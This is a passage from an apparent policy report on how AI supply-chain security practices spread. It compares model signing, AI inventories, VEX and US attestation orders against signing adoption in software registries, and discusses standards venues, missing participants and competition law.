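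Groups don't even agree on how long a "minimum" list should be. The volunteers aimed for 10 fields, Friedman and Leiserson suggest 21 for discussion, and the G7 list has 50 elements.

### Efforts that stalled

Other ideas had just as much support among specialists, but their adoption stalled or declined. Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a format in which a supplier states whether a known flaw affects its product. It could save customers a lot of unnecessary patching, but Hamer and colleagues heard at the July 2025 summit that uptake remained low. Participants said that the idea had come from a large supplier that wanted to cut its customer-support costs, that sharing information about vulnerabilities can expose a company to lawsuits, and that companies don't produce the statements unless told to. The supplier has to do the analysis and carries the risk of being wrong, while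 most of the benefit goes to its customers.

The American government tried to mandate shared practice. Since 2023 it had used a form on which a supplier's chief executive vouches for the company's development practices. Participants who met in July compared this to certifying that a kitchen is clean, which doesn't guarantee that the food is safe. In January 2025, Executive Order 14144 called for stronger, machine-readable attestations that would track provenance. Executive Order 14306 withdrew the requirement within months because, the participants said, nobody had thought it through sufficiently. The older form was still in force when they met.

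A supplier that had begun building a system for the new attestations would have wasted some of that work, and others may wait longer to respond to the next order. Buyers also have less leverage without a firm rule. Some vendors told agencies that, without a direct government requirement, nobody could make them hand over a full software inventory.

### What made people sign

The best evidence on adoption comes from ordinary software. Schorlemmer and colleagues compared signing in four registries, with these results for 2023:

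| Registry | Policy | Share signed | Valid signatures among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Compulsory since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (packaged software environments) | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Discouraged from 2018, abolished in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (changes to models) | Optional | 0.1% | 23.9% |

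Requiring signatures led more people to sign their packages, and good tools made the signatures more likely to be valid. All of Docker Hub's signatures were valid, partly because its tool won't upload a faulty one. The researchers found no increase in signing after famous attacks such as SolarWinds, the 2021 US order or the release of SLSA. People who had signed one package usually kept signing, so the main obstacle seems to be getting started.

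This was not a controlled experiment. Java developers may differ from people who upload models, and the researchers looked for effects only within six months, so they could have missed a slow change in company policy. PyPI has since provided a comparison. In November 2024 it introduced signed attestations, which it produces by default for projects that publish from GitHub through trusted publishing and PyPI's standard upload tool, so these projects need not change anything (PyPI, 2024). PyPI (2025) reports that 17 per cent of uploads in 2025 carried an attestation, while the old signatures had covered 0.2 per cent of files in 2023. No law or big customer required this large increase, though most uploads still lack an attestation.

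The next table sets the AI cases beside VEX, the withdrawn order and PyPI.

| Factor | Model signing | G7 list | VEX | US attestation order | PyPI attestations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working free tool | Yes | Generators that fill in some fields | Yes | No common one | Yes |
| Default in a hub | NVIDIA's only | No | No | No | Yes, for some projects |
| Large buyer's demand | None documented | Not yet | Little | US government, briefly | None needed |
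| Legal force | None | None | None | Withdrawn | None |
| Stable specification | Core format, since June 2025 | First version, May 2026 | Several competing formats | Never completed | Yes |
| Cost to the smallest participant | One command, plus learning how | Up to 50 elements to research | Analysis of each flaw, and legal risk | Unknown | Almost nothing |
| Result | All NVIDIA's own models on its hub | Too early to tell | Low uptake | None | 17% of uploads |

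The evidence best supports the view that informal agreement becomes shared practice when the place where people publish makes it a default or a rule. This fits NVIDIA, PyPI and Maven Central, as well as Hugging Face, which has no such default or rule. A working tool also matters, but it is not enough on its own, since Docker Hub had one and 99 per cent of its uploads stayed unsigned. A company that helps to write a specification evidently doesn't need a finished version before it starts, since NVIDIA started three months before OMS had one. Outsiders have more reason to wait, as shown by the company that had to redo its SLSA work.

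It is unclear from these cases whether publishers adopt a practice because it is the default or because it takes little effort, since a good default leaves them with almost nothing to do. Self-interest is another possible explanation in NVIDIA's case, because the company helped design the format, produces the models and runs the hub. The US order lacked a finished specification, a ready tool and lasting legal force, so its failure doesn't show which of these mattered most.

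Law and purchasing power remain mostly untested for AI. Morgan Lewis points out that American law already requires software inventories for medical devices, and that the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to give customers similar information. The EU requirement won't be tested soon, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Private rules can also be binding. The payment card industry's security standard requires companies to keep an inventory of their custom software and its outside components, without prescribing a format. Friedman and Leiserson propose a similar duty for AI suppliers at first, which needs no agreed list of fields, and a full bill of materials once a list exists. Their draft law would allow 540 days to agree on the list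 and another 180 to write it into contracts. They admit that in the first stage customers would have to trust a supplier's word that its private records are adequate.

### Where the work happens now

Several organisations now work on these questions, and they differ a good deal in who may join.

| Venue | Who takes part | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF | Anyone may join a working group; member companies fund it | Model signing, security of AI agents |
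| CoSAI | Anyone may contribute; sponsoring companies fund and help govern it | Guidance on signing and supply-chain risk |
| OWASP | Volunteers and corporate sponsors | CycloneDX, inventory tools |
| Frontier Model Forum | Only companies that develop the most advanced models | Private exchange of information about threats and flaws |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, including China's | The international version of SPDX |

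OpenSSF has gone furthest in turning discussion into tools. Its working group's agenda for May 2026 included a provenance trail covering a model's whole life and faster hashing of very large models on graphics processors (Open Source Summit, 2026). Mihai Maruseac, who chaired the group while at Google, had moved to OpenAI by then but still spoke on its panel, so the project has at least continued after one leader changed employer. OpenSSF awarded a modest $663,000 to all its technical projects in 2025, of which AI is only one part.

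Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members can compare incidents they wouldn't describe in public. Neither the hospital firm nor its data vendor could join.

### Who is missing

Anyone could join the volunteer group, but attending was harder for some than for others. It met every two weeks at 2 p.m. US Eastern time, which is 8 p.m. in most of Europe and 2 or 3 a.m. in Beijing. A firm with two engineers would struggle to send one regularly at any hour. None of the eight companies thanked in the OMS announcement mainly produces datasets, which may be one reason dataset signatures came later.

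The volunteers and small companies that compress models matter even more to people who run models on their own computers. These people mostly use compressed copies, so the original producer's signature doesn't help them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of such copies on Hugging Face, from 61 publishers, to see whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get an identical file. None of the 198 came with enough information to do this. The usual file format doesn't even have a field for the software environment used for the compression.

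The remedy may take little work. For four collections, Liu and Tsai added two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for compressing each part of the model. They could then reproduce seven of eight files exactly. They also found that one compiler setting gives identical results on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. But that setting isn't the default in llama.cpp, the program that most of these publishers use. Making it the default could help these users more than another signature from the laboratory would.

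Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, but the OMS announcement lists no Chinese producer among the companies it thanks, and China is not in the G7. ISO is the main venue where Chinese and American representatives already sit together, but it works slowly. China's absence is not a serious obstacle to signing, because Alibaba could sign its Qwen models with the free program without anyone's permission. It matters more for inventories, because a producer that had no part in choosing the fields may have records that don't match them, or may see the list as a tool of rival governments and ignore it.

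### Secrets, competition and vendors

Groups that want candour have to give up some openness. The volunteers published minutes with names and votes, so anyone can see that the winning name disappeared, but few companies would describe a failed security check in minutes like those. The S3C2 summits keep speakers anonymous and publish a summary. The G7 agencies published only their result and a few lines on how they reached it. A reasonable compromise is to discuss incidents privately and then draft any resulting standard in public, where people who weren't part of those discussions can object.

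Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest model producers treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the most widely used models will often have the least complete records. Like the G7 agencies, they want suppliers to mark the gaps, in the hope that customers will gradually come to expect suppliers to fill them.

Competition law limits what rivals may agree on, but a shared file format is unlikely to cause legal problems. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard is generally acceptable if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt it and everyone can obtain it on fair terms. OMS seems to meet all four conditions. A joint decision by the largest hubs to refuse unsigned models would be much riskier, because it could cut off small producers and the volunteers who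 compress models. A hub acting alone, as Maven Central did with its rule, avoids the problem of an agreement between rivals, and the registry evidence also favours this kind of step.

Vendors have a commercial interest in these practices. HiddenLayer sells security products for AI models, and two of the volunteer group's three leads worked for companies that would gain customers if inventories became compulsory. Such companies also do much of the unpaid work, and without them there might be no group. The practical safeguard is to make sure that users can switch vendors. With OMS, a company can check signatures without buying anything from the firms that designed the format. Inventories offer less protection so far. SPDX and CycloneDX are both open formats, but tools produce such different results that a customer who changes supplier may find that its old and new inventories don't match.
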